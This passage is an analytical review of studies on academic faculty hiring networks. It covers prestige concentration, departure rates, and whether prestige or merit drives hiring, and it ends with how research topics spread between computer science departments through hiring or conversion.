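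The count of 94 shows that the extra steepness is widespread but doesn't measure its size. In a field with thousands of hires, even a small difference from the shuffled networks will be statistically significant, while a small field may have too little data to reach significance.

A university that ranks high in one field usually ranks high in others. About 99% of the correlations between fields' rankings were positive, and nearly half were above 0.7. Five universities (Berkeley, Harvard, Stanford, Wisconsin–Madison and Columbia) held 248 of the 1,070 top-ten places across fields, while 64% of universities held none. These leading universities form a core that hires its own members' graduates and supplies faculty to a large periphery, but hires few of the periphery's graduates.

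The correlations are probably somewhat too high, because some professors are counted in two fields and the census does not record doctoral departments. A strong mathematics department can thus raise its university's rank in computer science. Neither problem is likely to explain correlations between distant fields. A field can also have its own hierarchy, as in pathology, whose ranking had an average correlation of only 0.2 with the others.

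### Who leaves

Concentration increases after hiring. Wapman and colleagues calculated the Gini coefficient separately for new professors, who had finished their doctorates within four years of their first recorded faculty job, and for everyone else. It was higher among the established professors in every field. This is probably not because older generations came from fewer universities, since the coefficient for all professors should then have fallen as those generations retired, and it stayed level throughout the decade.

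The better explanation is that professors trained at universities that produce few professors leave more often. Across academia they were nearly twice as likely to leave in a given year, and the pattern was statistically significant in 49 fields. To illustrate the effect with invented rates, suppose a group of 100 new professors is split evenly between those trained at leading universities and those trained elsewhere, and that 3% of the former and 6% of the latter leave each year. After ten years about 37 and 27 remain, so the leading universities' share has grown from 50% to 58%.

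Departures from the census include moves to colleges that award no doctorates, so some of the people counted as having left are still professors. The files on Netzschleuder list the number of years in which each ranked university's graduates stayed and the number in which they left, so readers can calculate departure rates for any of the 107 fields.

Professors with Canadian or British doctorates left at about the same rate as those with American ones. Those with doctorates from other countries left more often, and the difference was significant in 39 fields. The census records the country of the doctorate but not citizenship, so it cannot show whether visas contribute to the difference.

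Women held 36% of the posts for which the researchers could assign a gender. Their share rose in 80 fields, mainly because most of the professors who retired were men; among new hires it did not rise significantly in any field and fell in seven. The 2015 study had found slightly worse placement for women, but Wapman and colleagues found no significant difference in 82 fields. In the other 25, women moved down less often and were more often self-hires. Self-hires made up 9.1% of all professors (11.2% of women and 8.2% of men) and left at 1.2 times the rate of their colleagues. Every field had more self-hires than chance would produce, from 1.1 times as many in theatre to 29 times as many in nursing. Other countries have much higher rates, such as 36% in Russia and 73% in Portugal. *An analysis of doctoral prestige and faculty composition in Canadian mechanical engineering* (Lievers, Goggins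 and Arsenault, 2026) found more self-hires (17.5%) than women (16.7%).

### Other countries and a younger field

The numbers in later studies look very similar. Tian and colleagues analysed Chinese universities, and *Where are GIScience Faculty Hired from?* (Chen, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) covered geographic information science, the study of digital mapping and spatial data, in 27 countries. The table compares their results with the North American ones.

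| Professors counted | Leading share of universities | Share of professors they trained | Upward hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Canada, three disciplines | 25% | 71–86% | 9–14% |
| US, all fields | 20.4% | 80% | 5–23%, by field |
| Canada, mechanical engineering | 22% | 78% | 6.6% moved up a tier |
| China, all fields | 22% | 78% | 9.3% |
| Worldwide, geographic information science | 25% | 70.4% | not measured |

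Much of the agreement in the third column comes from how the researchers counted. Lievers and colleagues found 235 universities that had trained Canada's mechanical engineering professors. Most of these universities were foreign, and 181 had trained three professors or fewer. Including so many universities that trained few professors makes the largest producers a smaller share of the total. The American figure includes only domestic universities, so it leaves out the foreign ones that trained only a few professors. If we count only the 38 Canadian universities in the study, the eight largest producers (21%) trained 413 of 669 professors, or 62%. Canadian training is therefore considerably less concentrated than the 78% suggests.

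The Canadian hierarchy is also incomplete at the top. Lievers and colleagues sorted the 38 universities into four tiers, with only Toronto and McGill in the first. Of the 90 professors at those two, 53 had trained outside the 38. MIT had trained 29 of the professors in the study, more than all but seven of the Canadian universities. The ranking leaves out these hires, so it can't be used to tell whether they were moves up or down.

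Tian and colleagues report a Gini coefficient of 0.78 for China and wrongly infer from it that 22% of universities trained 78% of the professors. That split would give a coefficient of 0.56 if the universities within each group trained equal numbers of professors. In the American census, 20.4% of universities trained 80% of the professors, and the coefficient is 0.75. China therefore looks more concentrated than the United States by the coefficient but less concentrated by the split.

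Chinese hiring also looks steeper, with 9.3% of computer science hires moving up the hierarchy, against 12% in the United States. But Tian and colleagues used minimum violation ranking, while the American figure comes from SpringRank. Minimum violation ranking should normally give a lower share on the same data, so the difference in method may explain the whole three-point gap. The Chinese data also exclude scientists who trained abroad, whom the leading universities increasingly prefer. Still, the hierarchy within the data is real, since it was significantly steeper than in randomly rewired networks.

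Tian and colleagues conclude that moving up the ranking has become harder over time. The share of upward hires fell from 9.9% for people who finished doctorates in 1990–2000 to 8% for the following decade, and the average drop grew from 17% to 19% of the ranking. But the overall share was 9.3% and the earliest group is the smallest, so the latest decade's share must have been above 9.3%, unless the researchers ranked the universities afresh for each decade, in which case the shares aren't strictly comparable. The earliest group also includes only people whose careers lasted long enough for them to register with ORCID, the database of researchers that supplied the data, which opened in 2012.

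Measured concentration can depend heavily on the choice of data. *Global Faculty Networks and U.S. Doctoral Graduates' Monopoly*, another analysis of ORCID records, gives Gini coefficients for broad areas in 20 countries in its supplement. Those for the United States run from 0.40 to 0.63, compared with 0.67 to 0.77 in Wapman and colleagues' census. Medicine is the most concentrated area in the ORCID data but ties with education as the least concentrated in the census. The ORCID analysis includes full-time staff outside the tenure track and covers only people who registered, either of which could contribute to the differences.

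Chen and colleagues' figures give little support to their conclusion that placements in geographic information science are more evenly spread than in other disciplines. The leading quarter of universities had trained 70.4% of the professors, barely below the range in the 2015 study, and the top five had trained 15.4%. Most professors in the United States (88%) and China (79%) had domestic doctorates, so the worldwide figures combine several national job markets, and no university can dominate the combined total as it could a single country. Wuhan University trained 52 of the professors, or 5.5% of the worldwide total. If nearly all of them work in China, where the study found 253 professors, Wuhan trained about a fifth of the professors there.

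Volunteers collected these data, and coverage outside Western countries is thin, so the exact shares are uncertain. A young field's main training centres can differ from the universities that lead overall. This field got its name only in 1991, and its two largest American producers, the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Ohio State, are not among the five universities that dominate American academia.

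Differences are most trustworthy when they come from one dataset analysed by one method. Wapman and colleagues' census provides good evidence that faculty hiring is steeper in economics than in computer science, and less steep in medicine than in the humanities. A gap of a few points between two countries is much weaker evidence of a real difference until somebody applies the same rules to both.

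### From a field's average to one candidate

The 12% figure for upward hires in computer science covers only people who became professors, so it is not a graduate's chance of moving up. Most graduates do not become professors. Lievers and colleagues cite an estimate that 15% of American doctoral graduates in 2015 had a faculty post within three years.

The share of professors who moved up the hierarchy varies widely with where they trained. Most trained at leading universities, so there were few higher-ranked universities they could have moved to. In the Canadian data, 3.9% of professors who had trained in the second tier worked in a higher one, compared with 9.0% for the third tier and 17.6% for the fourth. But the higher share does not mean that fourth-tier graduates had better chances of a faculty job, because the 22 universities in that tier had trained only about five professors each,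 while Toronto and McGill had trained 77 each.

The figures also don't show causes. Wapman and colleagues suggest that a university might rank high in many fields because its name influences hiring committees, or because its resources make its researchers more productive, and their data fit both explanations. Advisors may matter too. Lievers and colleagues traced the advisors of 1,067 Canadian professors and found 11 people who had each supervised at least five of the professors. A university with one or two such advisors could rank high in a small field even if committees ignored its name.

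## Whether prestige or merit decides who is hired

There are three common explanations for why graduates of a few universities fill most faculty posts. All three could be true at once, so the practical question is how much each contributes.

The selection explanation is that leading universities admit abler students, who would have done well anywhere. The environment explanation is that leading universities make people more productive, because they offer better advisors, more money and more colleagues. The signalling explanation is that a famous university's name itself helps a candidate, because committees cannot fully judge the candidate's work or don't have time to read it.

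Using prestige as a signal can be reasonable. A committee with 300 applications may use the name of an applicant's university to guess at things the files do not show, much as a lender uses a credit score. If those guesses are right on average, the name is informative, though relying on it still disadvantages able graduates of little-known departments. Committees may also give the name more weight than it deserves, for instance because their members enjoy announcing a hire from Harvard.

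| Explanation | Two candidates have equal ability and equal records | A professor moves to a more prestigious university | Committees cannot see where candidates trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Equal chances | Output stays the same | Leading universities' graduates keep their advantage |
| Environment | Equal chances | Output rises | They keep their advantage |
| Signalling | The graduate of the more prestigious university does better | Output stays the same | They lose some of their advantage |

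The predictions for equally able candidates are the hardest to check, because researchers cannot observe ability and use publications instead. If two candidates have published the same amount and the one from the more prestigious university gets the better job, the committee may have been swayed by the university's name, or that candidate may have had better papers, stronger letters or a better talk.

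### What a fair system would produce

Defenders of current hiring reply that fair committees would also draw most professors from a few universities. Miuccio and colleagues made this argument about a six-fold over-representation of graduates from prestigious universities. A difference of less than one standard deviation in average ability could produce a gap that large. Suppose that ability follows a bell curve with the same spread at every university, and that committees hire everyone at least two standard deviations above the average graduate of an ordinary university. About 2.3% of graduates from ordinary universities would qualify. If average ability at a leading university is 0.9 standard deviations higher, 13.6% of its graduates would qualify, about six times the share.

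When jobs are scarcer, a smaller difference in averages produces the same six-fold gap. With the bar at three standard deviations, a difference of 0.6 is enough.

Ability alone is a less plausible explanation for hiring in English, where graduates of the top six programmes were 59 times as likely as those of the bottom half to get jobs at the 28 highest-ranked universities. By the same arithmetic, for ability alone to produce that gap, the average graduate of the top six would have to be 1.7 standard deviations ahead of the average graduate of the bottom half, or abler than about 96% of that group. Admissions committees choose students before most of them have done any serious research, so it is hard to believe that they sort applicants this well. However, some of the difference in ability could have developed during the doctorate, and some graduates of the lower-ranked programmes may never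 have applied to the 28.

The rewired networks in Wapman and colleagues' census do not settle whether prestige or merit decides who is hired, because they keep the number of graduates each university places in faculty jobs unchanged, and the dispute is about why those numbers are so unequal.

Selection also begins long before anyone applies for a doctorate. Morgan, LaBerge and colleagues (2022), in *Socioeconomic Roots of Academic Faculty*, surveyed 7,204 professors in eight disciplines at American universities that award doctorates. The professors were up to 25 times as likely as the general public to have a parent with a PhD. This rate was nearly twice as high at prestigious universities and had barely changed in 50 years. The researchers also estimated that the median professor grew up in a household with an income 23.7% above the general public's.

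A parent with a doctorate can explain which programmes place their students in academic jobs and how to approach an advisor. Such parents may also pass on ability or a taste for research, and a survey of professors cannot separate these influences. It also cannot show at which stage people are filtered out, because it omits those who left the path to a professorship in college, at doctoral admission or on the job market. It does show that a committee could judge candidates strictly on their work and still hire from a group heavily shaped by family background, so fair treatment of applicants does not mean that everyone had an equal chance to become one.

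### Prestige and publications in computer science

Way, Larremore and Clauset (2016), in *Gender, Productivity, and Prestige in Computer Science Faculty Hiring Networks*, compared several influences on hiring. They used the hand-collected roster of 205 departments, limited to the 2,659 professors who had earned their doctorate at one of these departments and started their first assistant professorship at one between 1970 and 2011.

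They then simulated each year's job market. They separated the people who had found jobs that year from the posts they had filled, and matched them up again one post at a time, with the more prestigious departments tending to choose early. In the simulation, a candidate's chance of getting a particular post is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−x·w))

Here x is a list of features, such as the candidate's publications and the difference in prestige between the doctoral university and the employer, and w is the list of weights on those features. The researchers adjusted the weights until the simulated candidates ended up at departments ranked as close as possible to their real employers.

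The researchers added features to the model one at a time, each time choosing the one that most reduced the remaining error. The difference in prestige between the two universities came first and publications second. The employer's own prestige also improved the predictions, and its weight suggested that the most prestigious departments were choosier. A postdoc, a temporary research job after the doctorate, improved the predictions slightly, but only in combination with whether the two universities were in the same region. Since the model already included publications, a postdoc seems to have helped mainly by giving people more time to publish.

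Adding gender did not significantly improve the predictions, but gender's estimated weight implied that a woman needed about one more paper than an otherwise equal man to get the same job.

This is good evidence that both prestige and publications go with better first jobs, but the design probably exaggerates how much better prestige predicts them. Way and colleagues took their prestige ranking from the same network of hires, so it already contains some of the outcomes it is used to predict. Their measure of publications is also crude. It compares each person's number of papers with the norm in their subfields, but counts a workshop paper the same as a celebrated journal article. If committees care about the quality of papers, and graduates of prestigious universities write better ones, the analysis will attribute some of the effect of quality to prestige.

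The professors who moved up the hierarchy had published slightly more than those who moved down. Their median publication scores differed by about 0.12 standard deviations among both men and women. Graduates of less prestigious universities may therefore have to publish slightly more to make up for their university's lower prestige.

All 2,659 people had found faculty jobs, which limits what we can learn from comparing them. Suppose committees gave each candidate zero to ten points for prestige, added one point per paper, and hired everyone with at least ten points. A candidate with two prestige points would need eight papers, while one with seven would need three. Among those hired, people from less prestigious universities would tend to have more papers, even if prestige and papers were unrelated among all graduates.

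### Starting from the graduates

Headworth and Freese avoided this problem by starting with all the sociology doctorates that American universities had awarded over five years and checking which graduates obtained tenure-track jobs in research-oriented sociology departments. The doctoral programme very strongly predicted who got these jobs, but it predicted students' publications and awards before graduation about as well. The researchers therefore concluded that prestige works mostly through such achievements or as a sign of quality, rather than through a preference for the name alone.

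Headworth and Freese's finding weakens the caste metaphor, because achievements would matter little in a caste system. But it doesn't show where the achievements came from. A student at a leading programme may publish more because the programme chose well, because an advisor offered a place on a good project, or because a well-known professor helped get a paper through peer review. Selection and environment both predict this finding, and committees that look only at publications would reward either.

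A political science study seems to have produced a contrary result. Scott Desposato followed more than 400 doctoral students who entered the job market in 2023 and recorded whether they had a tenure-track assistant professorship by the following autumn. Dolan (2026), in *Women and underrepresented minorities have higher tenure-track placement rates*, reported that publications, research field and demographic identity predicted success much better than the prestige of the candidate's university.

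*Is Academia Biased Against White Men?* (Stewart-Williams, 2026) describes the design of Desposato's study in more detail. After controlling for the rank of the doctoral programme, publications, subfield and whether the candidate had finished the degree, Desposato found that women and candidates from underrepresented minorities still did considerably better than other men. Of the publications compared, only a solo article in the American Political Science Review, the discipline's leading journal, helped a candidate more than either demographic characteristic did. Stewart-Williams, whose newsletter argues that universities discriminate against white men, takes this as evidence of discrimination, but concedes that candidates may have differed in unmeasured ways or applied for different jobs.

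Prestige could matter little for getting a tenure-track post of any kind but a great deal for getting one at a university that awards doctorates. This would help reconcile Desposato's weak result for prestige with the other evidence, because Desposato counted any tenure-track post, including those at colleges that award no doctorates, while the hiring networks count only universities that do. *Where You Earn Your PhD Matters*, a study of placement in political science, found that the top 20% of departments had trained 75% of the faculty at research universities, and the bottom half less than 5%. In ten years, forty-nine programmes had placed no graduates in tenure-track posts at departments with doctoral programmes.

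Controlling for publications also removes any benefit of prestige that works through them. If a leading programme helps its students to publish and the publications get them jobs, that benefit will appear as an effect of publications. Headworth and Freese's results suggest that this indirect benefit is substantial.

The sample is also small. If half of 400 candidates came from higher-ranked programmes, and about half of all candidates found jobs, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in success rates only if the difference were at least about 14 percentage points. It could easily miss an advantage of five or ten points, which would matter a lot to a student choosing a programme.

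Desposato's study is therefore a warning against treating research universities as the whole job market. But it doesn't suggest that graduates of little-known programmes can easily get jobs in departments that train future professors.

### Who vouches for a candidate

Committees also know who has worked with the candidate, which they couldn't learn from a publication count or a university's name. Dies, Liu and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *Forecasting Faculty Placement from Patterns in Co-authorship Networks*, tried to predict which American computer scientists would get their first faculty job at a top-ten department. They took the top ten from CSRankings, which ranks departments by publications, because using a ranking based on hiring would have been circular.

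Their data covered 1,974 people who started faculty jobs between 2010 and 2020, 445 of them in a top-ten department. They trained their models on people who started by 2017 and tested them on those who started later. Some models used only the rank of the doctoral department, some used publication records, and some also used the coauthorship network from before each person was hired.

The accuracy measure combines the share of predicted top-ten hires that were correct with the share of actual top-ten hires that the model found. Including the coauthor network improved this measure by 8.5% over doctoral rank alone, 10.1% over publication records alone, and 7.3% over the two together. The publication records already included the number of papers written with professors at top-ten departments, so the network added information beyond having a prominent coauthor. The gains were largest for top-ten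 departments and shrank when the researchers widened the target to the top 20, 30, 40 or 50.

Dies and colleagues suggest that coauthors stand in for the people who write a candidate's recommendation letters. This fits signalling, with individuals as well as a university endorsing the candidate. But a coauthor has watched the candidate work and may know more about their ability than a committee could learn from the file. Able students may also attract well-placed coauthors. Better predictions from coauthorship data therefore don't show whether committees reward connections or the ability that led to them.

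Some of the gain from adding the coauthor network may also come from the type of model used. The models that used the network were graph neural networks, which are designed for such data, while the models without it were of other types. The researchers adjusted for differences between model types, but no type of trained model was tested both with and without the network. Like Way and colleagues, they studied only people who had found jobs.

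### What the workplace adds

If leading universities make their staff more productive, a professor's output should depend on where they work now. *Productivity, Prominence, and the Effects of Academic Environment* (Way, Morgan and colleagues, 2019) tested this on 2,453 early-career professors in the same 205 computer science departments. It compared pairs of professors who had trained at similarly prestigious universities but worked at different ones, and pairs who worked at similarly prestigious universities but had trained at different ones.

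Productivity correlated with the prestige of the current workplace but not with that of the doctoral university, while citations correlated with both. The researchers also found that the workplace predicted output better than prestigious departments' selective hiring or retention of the people who publish most. They concluded that a good first job preserves an early lead by making later success easier.

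Doctoral prestige is not linked to productivity among colleagues in these data, but we would expect this even if committees were right to consider prestige. If a department appoints one person from a famous university and another from an obscure one, the second must have had other strengths. If the committee weighed everything correctly, the two should go on to publish about equally. If it overvalued the famous university, that university's graduates should publish less than their colleagues. They do not, which counts against the view that committees are badly misled, at least about how many papers someone will write.

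Zhang, Wapman and colleagues (2022), in *Labor Advantages Drive the Greater Productivity of Faculty at Elite Universities*, used data on 78,802 tenure-track professors at 262 American universities to study why professors at prestigious universities publish more. These universities have more funded doctoral students and postdocs, so their professors lead larger research groups, which leads to more papers in fields where groups publish together. The number of papers that professors wrote without members of their group did not increase much with prestige, and neither did the output of individual group members.

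This result is some evidence against selection, since abler professors should also write more on their own. It isn't decisive, because the head of a large laboratory has little time for solo work and may have attracted the group by being good. The finding about group members matters for hiring because, if students at elite universities are not much more productive than students elsewhere, publications alone can't explain the whole advantage of elite graduates on the job market. Headworth and Freese found a strong link between programme and student publishing, but they studied sociology, where many students publish nothing and a single article can set a candidate apart.

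### Professors who moved

The strongest challenge to the environment explanation comes from tracking professors who change universities. Yan and Ni linked the careers of their 11,535 movers to publication records covering up to five years before and after each move. Comparing professors with their own past controls for constant differences in ability, which Way, Morgan and colleagues could not do.

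They first projected each mover's trend from before the move and compared it with what happened afterward. On average, output stayed within about 5% of the projection, and moves to more prestigious universities brought no lasting gain. Citations per paper, adjusted for field, were about 11% below the projection after four years. The clearest change was that the share of new coauthors rose by about two percentage points.

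They then matched 6,837 of the movers with three colleagues each who had stayed. These colleagues were in the same department, held the same rank, had finished their doctorates within two years of the mover and had published at a similar rate. Over the next three years, the movers' output changed by 0.6% less than their colleagues'. Given the margin of error, an average gain over their colleagues of more than about 1% is unlikely.

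Yan and Ni conclude that prestigious universities mainly attract professors who are already productive, and that prestige may work more as a signal for sorting people than as a cause of productivity. They caution that people choose when and where to move, so other changes in a professor's life may coincide with the move.

#### Career stage

A new assistant professor needs money, equipment and students, while an established one brings grants, projects and collaborators to a new job. The workplace might therefore matter a lot in a first job and little afterwards. Yan and Ni accept that universities shape training and early networks, but their data do not cover the years before a first appointment.

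But some of their movers were assistant professors, and these did not gain either once the researchers had removed the earlier trend. That adjustment is least reliable for assistant professors. Suppose one publishes two, three and four papers in the three years before the year of a move. A straight line through those numbers projects ten papers in the fifth year after the move. If the professor publishes eight that year but would have levelled off at six without the move, then the move helped, even though eight is below the projection. Career stage may therefore explain part of the conflict, but the results for assistant professors are too uncertain to show it.

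Full professors' output, by contrast, fell by 4–5% after a move, but after five years their citation impact was 25–35% above its earlier path. They may have turned to fewer and better projects, or readers may pay more attention to the same work when it comes from a more famous university. The result for full professors needs confirmation, because the matched comparison of all ranks showed only a small and statistically insignificant increase in citations.

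#### Group size

Zhang and colleagues' explanation implies that moving to a richer university should raise a professor's output slowly, because the professor has to recruit students, who then need several years to produce much. The matched comparison ended three years after the move, before most of the new students would have finished their doctorates.

The differences between fields give this explanation some support. In engineering and in medicine and health, output was about 6% higher five years after a move, and in applied sciences it was about 11% higher after four. The humanities, where professors mostly work alone, showed no gain. However, the natural sciences also depend on research groups, and their largest gain was only 3%, which was not statistically significant. These figures are for the best year in each field and include moves in every direction, so they probably overstate the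 gains. Yan and Ni did not measure group size. Counting each mover's students and postdocs before and after the move would test the explanation directly.

#### Method

Much of the conflict may come from what the researchers compared. Way, Morgan and colleagues compared people at very different universities. Almost 45% of the moves Yan and Ni studied were between universities in the same fifth of the ranking, so the environment may hardly have changed.

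The matched comparison also combines moves up with moves down. If every upward move (35.2% of moves) raised output by 6% and every downward move (20.0%) reduced it by 6%, the average change would be about 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. The comparison therefore rules out a large benefit from changing jobs in general, but not a modest benefit from moving up.

The matching also left out about four in ten movers, typically people in small departments without comparable colleagues. A comparison with other professors without the close matching gave a more favourable result, with movers publishing 1.2 to 1.8 more papers a year after the move, relative to the year before it. Yan and Ni attribute this to momentum, since the movers' output had already been rising. That is reasonable, but the conclusion then depends on how well they estimated the momentum.

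These studies suggest that a more prestigious workplace gives an established professor a modest boost at most, and probably a larger one in fields that depend on large groups. A large effect on a first job remains possible. The doctoral department matters more for hiring, but none of the studies of professors tests what would have happened if the same student had trained somewhere else.

### A trial that could separate the explanations

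Signalling is the easiest of the three to test by experiment. Departments would send real applications to their usual readers, with the doctoral university hidden in a random half of the files. If graduates of leading universities reached the shortlist more often when readers could see the university's name, the name itself would have caused the difference.

Experiments of this kind on gender have produced conflicting results. Way and colleagues describe one in which professors rated applicants higher when the résumé had a man's name, and another that found a two-to-one preference for women. They object that the second used hypothetical candidates without publications, presentations or letters, so it may not reflect real decisions. Real applications include this material, but letters and coauthors often reveal where a candidate trained, and hiding them too would remove evidence that committees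 have good reason to use. A sensible compromise is to hide the university and the letters in the first round only, and to ask readers afterwards to guess where each candidate trained.

Suppose that 10% of leading universities' graduates reach the shortlist when their university's name is hidden and 12% when it is visible. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the trial would need about 3,900 of these graduates' applications in each half. If a typical search attracted 100 of them, that would take 78 searches. Having different readers assess both versions of every file would reduce the number of searches needed.

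Even a clear result would not show whether committees were wrong to use the name. To find that out, researchers would have to follow the candidates who benefited from it and see whether their later work justified the choice, while allowing for the advantages their jobs gave them.

To separate the effects of selection and environment, researchers would need to send similar students to different universities. A leading doctoral programme usually has more good applicants than places, and could draw lots among those near the cut-off. The winners and losers would be equally able on average, so any later difference in their research would come from where they trained. A difference in the jobs they got would reflect both their training and their university's name. To estimate how much was due to the name, researchers could include these same people in the hidden-name trial when they applied for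 posts.

If 10% of the winners and 5% of the losers became professors, detecting the difference would take about 440 people in each group. Twenty programmes that each drew lots for ten places a year could recruit them in three years, but it would take another decade to see who became a professor. Many losers would also go to programmes nearly as prestigious as the one that turned them down, which would shrink the difference between the groups. The lottery should therefore include programmes from the middle of the hierarchy, where losing the draw could mean a larger drop in prestige.

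A weaker version could start now, using old admissions records to identify applicants who narrowly won or narrowly missed a place at a graduate school. Researchers could trace both groups through dissertations, publications and staff directories. The two groups are not identical, but they are far more alike than the graduates of Harvard and those of a programme that has never placed a professor.

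## How a research topic reaches new departments

A few universities place a large number of professors, who take their research topics with them to new jobs. A department can take up a topic in two ways. In adoption by hiring, it appoints somebody who already works on the topic. In adoption by conversion, an existing professor starts to work on it, perhaps after reading a paper or talking to a collaborator. A new field such as AI safety has to begin with conversions, because at first there is nobody to hire.

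A department can adopt a topic by hiring someone who works on it, but this requires a vacancy and a candidate, and most candidates come from the universities that place many graduates. Existing professors can also take up the topic without any hiring, so it can in principle reach any department whose professors are able to learn it. How much the founder of a field should care about prestige depends partly on which route topics usually take.

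### Telling hiring from conversion

We can separate the two routes using publication dates if we also know when each professor arrived. *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas* classifies each computer science department by the first person there to publish on the topic. The department adopted the topic by hiring if that person is a newcomer who had already worked on it and continues to publish on it, and by conversion if that person was already on the staff.

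Research done before a move can take years to appear in print, so the rule counts anything published within two years of arrival as earlier work. Suppose that in 2004 a professor joins a department where nobody has published on quantum computing. If the professor publishes on it in 2005 and again in 2008, the department adopted the topic by hiring. If the professor's first paper on it appears in 2008, the department adopted it by conversion.

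The rule can misclassify people in both directions. It counts a newcomer who discovers a topic in the first month and publishes quickly as a specialist the department hired. It can also treat a specialist whose earlier titles lack the usual keywords as someone who took up the topic after being hired. The researchers worry mainly about missed specialists and call their count of hiring adoptions conservative, but the two-year allowance tends to inflate that count.

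The rule also counts a department as having adopted a topic even if only one professor has written a paper or two on it. Such a department may not teach the topic or have any students working on it.

### Five topics in computer science

The researchers examined 200,476 papers by 2,583 professors whose doctoral department and first assistant professorship they knew. They chose five topics and asked at least two experts on each for a list of keywords. They then searched the papers' titles for these keywords and checked the matches by hand.

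Two of the topics were quantum computing and deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. Topic modelling finds themes in large collections of text. Incremental computation updates a result when the input changes, without starting again. Mechanism design devises rules, such as those of an auction, that lead self-interested people to a good outcome.

Departments adopted these topics 241 times, and each topic reached between 11% and 58% of departments. Hiring accounted for 88 of the adoptions (37%) and conversion for the other 153.

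In 81% of the 88 hiring adoptions, the newcomer had trained at a more prestigious university than the one that hired them. Hiring in general would produce the same share, since about 12% of computer science professors have moved up the hierarchy and about 7% are self-hires, which leaves about 81% who have moved down. The 81% of adoptions is therefore not separate evidence that ideas flow down the hierarchy.

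Some adoptions would look like hiring adoptions by chance, even if newcomers never brought topics with them. To estimate how many, the researchers ran a permutation test. They kept each professor's arrival date and number of papers per year but shuffled the titles across all professors, so a database specialist might now have a paper on quantum computing. They then counted the adoptions again. The p-value in the table is the estimated probability that shuffled titles would give a hiring share at least as high as the real one.

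| Topic | Papers | Adoptions by hiring | Expected with shuffled titles | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism design | 122 | 48% | 21% | 0.01 |
| Incremental computation | 71 | 39% | 20% | 0.01 |
| Topic modelling | 217 | 35% | 23% | 0.01 |
| Quantum computing | 167 | 32% | 22% | 0.01 |
| Deep learning | 1,116 | 35% | 34% | 0.34 |

For four of the topics, this is good evidence that new hires bring their subjects with them. It does not show how much later the topic would have arrived without them. If a department had not hired a specialist in topic modelling in 2005, for example, one of its existing faculty might have taken up the subject by 2006.

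### Why deep learning looks different

For deep learning, the share of adoptions by hiring was no higher than chance would produce. The researchers offer several possible reasons. Their data cover only some professors, so they may have missed hires who brought the topic with them. Deep learning may be less specialised than the other topics, or harder to define. It may also have been such a good idea that professors everywhere took it up without a new hire bringing it to them.

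If the last explanation were right, hiring would account for a smaller share of adoptions in deep learning than in other topics. But the share was 35%, the same as for topic modelling and higher than for quantum computing. Deep learning differs in the share expected by chance, which was 34%. It had at least five times as many papers as any other topic, so after shuffling, many more professors would have had a deep learning title both before and after they joined a department. That probably raised the expected share and made any real effect of hiring harder to detect.

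The dates may also matter, because the roster is from 2011–12, just before deep learning became hugely popular, and so cannot include the specialists whom departments hired during the boom. If the publication records run later than the roster, they would still include professors on the roster who switched to deep learning in those years.

*Drivers and Barriers of AI Adoption and Use in Scientific Research* (2023) suggests, as an argument rather than a finding, that scientists who are unsure about AI copy the methods of colleagues at their own institution. Such copying would mostly explain how a topic grows within a department that already has it. The permutation test counts only the first person in each department to work on the topic, who has no colleague there to copy.

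The result for deep learning therefore doesn't show that popular topics spread without hiring. Conversion was the more common route for all five topics.

### How far a simulated idea spreads

The same researchers then asked how far an idea would travel if it moved mainly through hiring. They borrowed a model from the study of epidemics and ran it on the network of 205 computer science departments:

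1. One department starts with the idea.
2. Each arrow from that department to an employer of its graduates gets one chance to pass the idea on, with probability p.
3. Each department that has just adopted the idea does the same in the next round. No department ever gives the idea up.
4. The run ends when a round produces no new adoptions.

The researchers repeated this many times starting from each department and recorded the average share of departments reached. They describe p as the quality of the idea.

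In the field of five universities from the section on rankings, A has placed four graduates at B, so with p = 0.1 the chance that A passes an idea directly to B is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. D has placed one graduate, at E, and E has placed none. The table gives the average number of departments that end up with the idea, including the one that started it.

| Idea starts at | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
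| A | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5 |
| B | 1.9 | 4.3 | 5 |
| C | 1.5 | 3.4 | 5 |
| D | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| E | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |

A higher p closes the gap between A and C, but it helps D little and E not at all, because ideas travel through hiring only from the university that trains a researcher to the one that employs them. The full simulation gave similar results. Ideas from prestigious departments spread further, and the advantage was largest for ideas with a low p, which also circulated for longer if they started near the top. Ideas with a high p spread widely from most departments but were unlikely to reach the whole network from the least prestigious ones. Clauset, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that quite good ideas may originate "in the middle of the pack".

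Real ideas also travel through papers, conferences and conversation, so the researchers added jumps. Each department that adopts the idea also gets one chance, with probability q, to pass it to a random department that it cannot reach through hiring. An idea from E could then jump to A and spread from there. With p fixed at 0.1, jumps modestly helped the least prestigious departments and made almost no difference at the top, even when q was very high.

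This is a weak test of the other channels. Department A can already reach every other department through hiring, so under these rules it never jumps, and jumps could not have helped it. A department that has placed fifty graduates has fifty chances to pass on an idea through hiring, but at most one jump. Yet in the researchers' own data, 63% of adoptions came through conversion, the route that jumps are supposed to represent.

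### The trade-off between prestige and p

The researchers also estimated how much higher p has to be to make up for a less prestigious starting point. They sorted departments into ten equal groups by prestige and plotted how far ideas spread from each group as p increased. Then they looked for a way to rescale p that would put all ten curves on top of each other. The formula they found is

p* = −p / log(1 − d)

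Here d is the prestige decile, which is 0.1 for the top tenth of departments, 0.2 for the next tenth and so on. Two ideas with the same p* should spread equally far. For the top decile, −log(0.9) is 0.105, and for the fifth, −log(0.5) is 0.693. An idea from the fifth decile therefore needs 6.6 times the p (0.693 / 0.105) to spread as far as one from the top decile.

| Decile (d) | p needed, relative to the top decile |
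|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 |
| 0.3 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 6.6 |
| 0.7 | 11.4 |
| 0.9 | 21.9 |
| 1.0 | infinite |

The formula is undefined for the bottom decile, where d = 1, because it requires the logarithm of zero. As d approaches 1, p* falls to zero for any p, which would mean that no idea from the bottom tenth ever spreads. Labelling each decile by its midpoint (0.05, 0.15 and so on) would avoid this problem, but it would change the ratio between the fifth decile and the top from 6.6 to 11.7, and the curves might then no longer line up.

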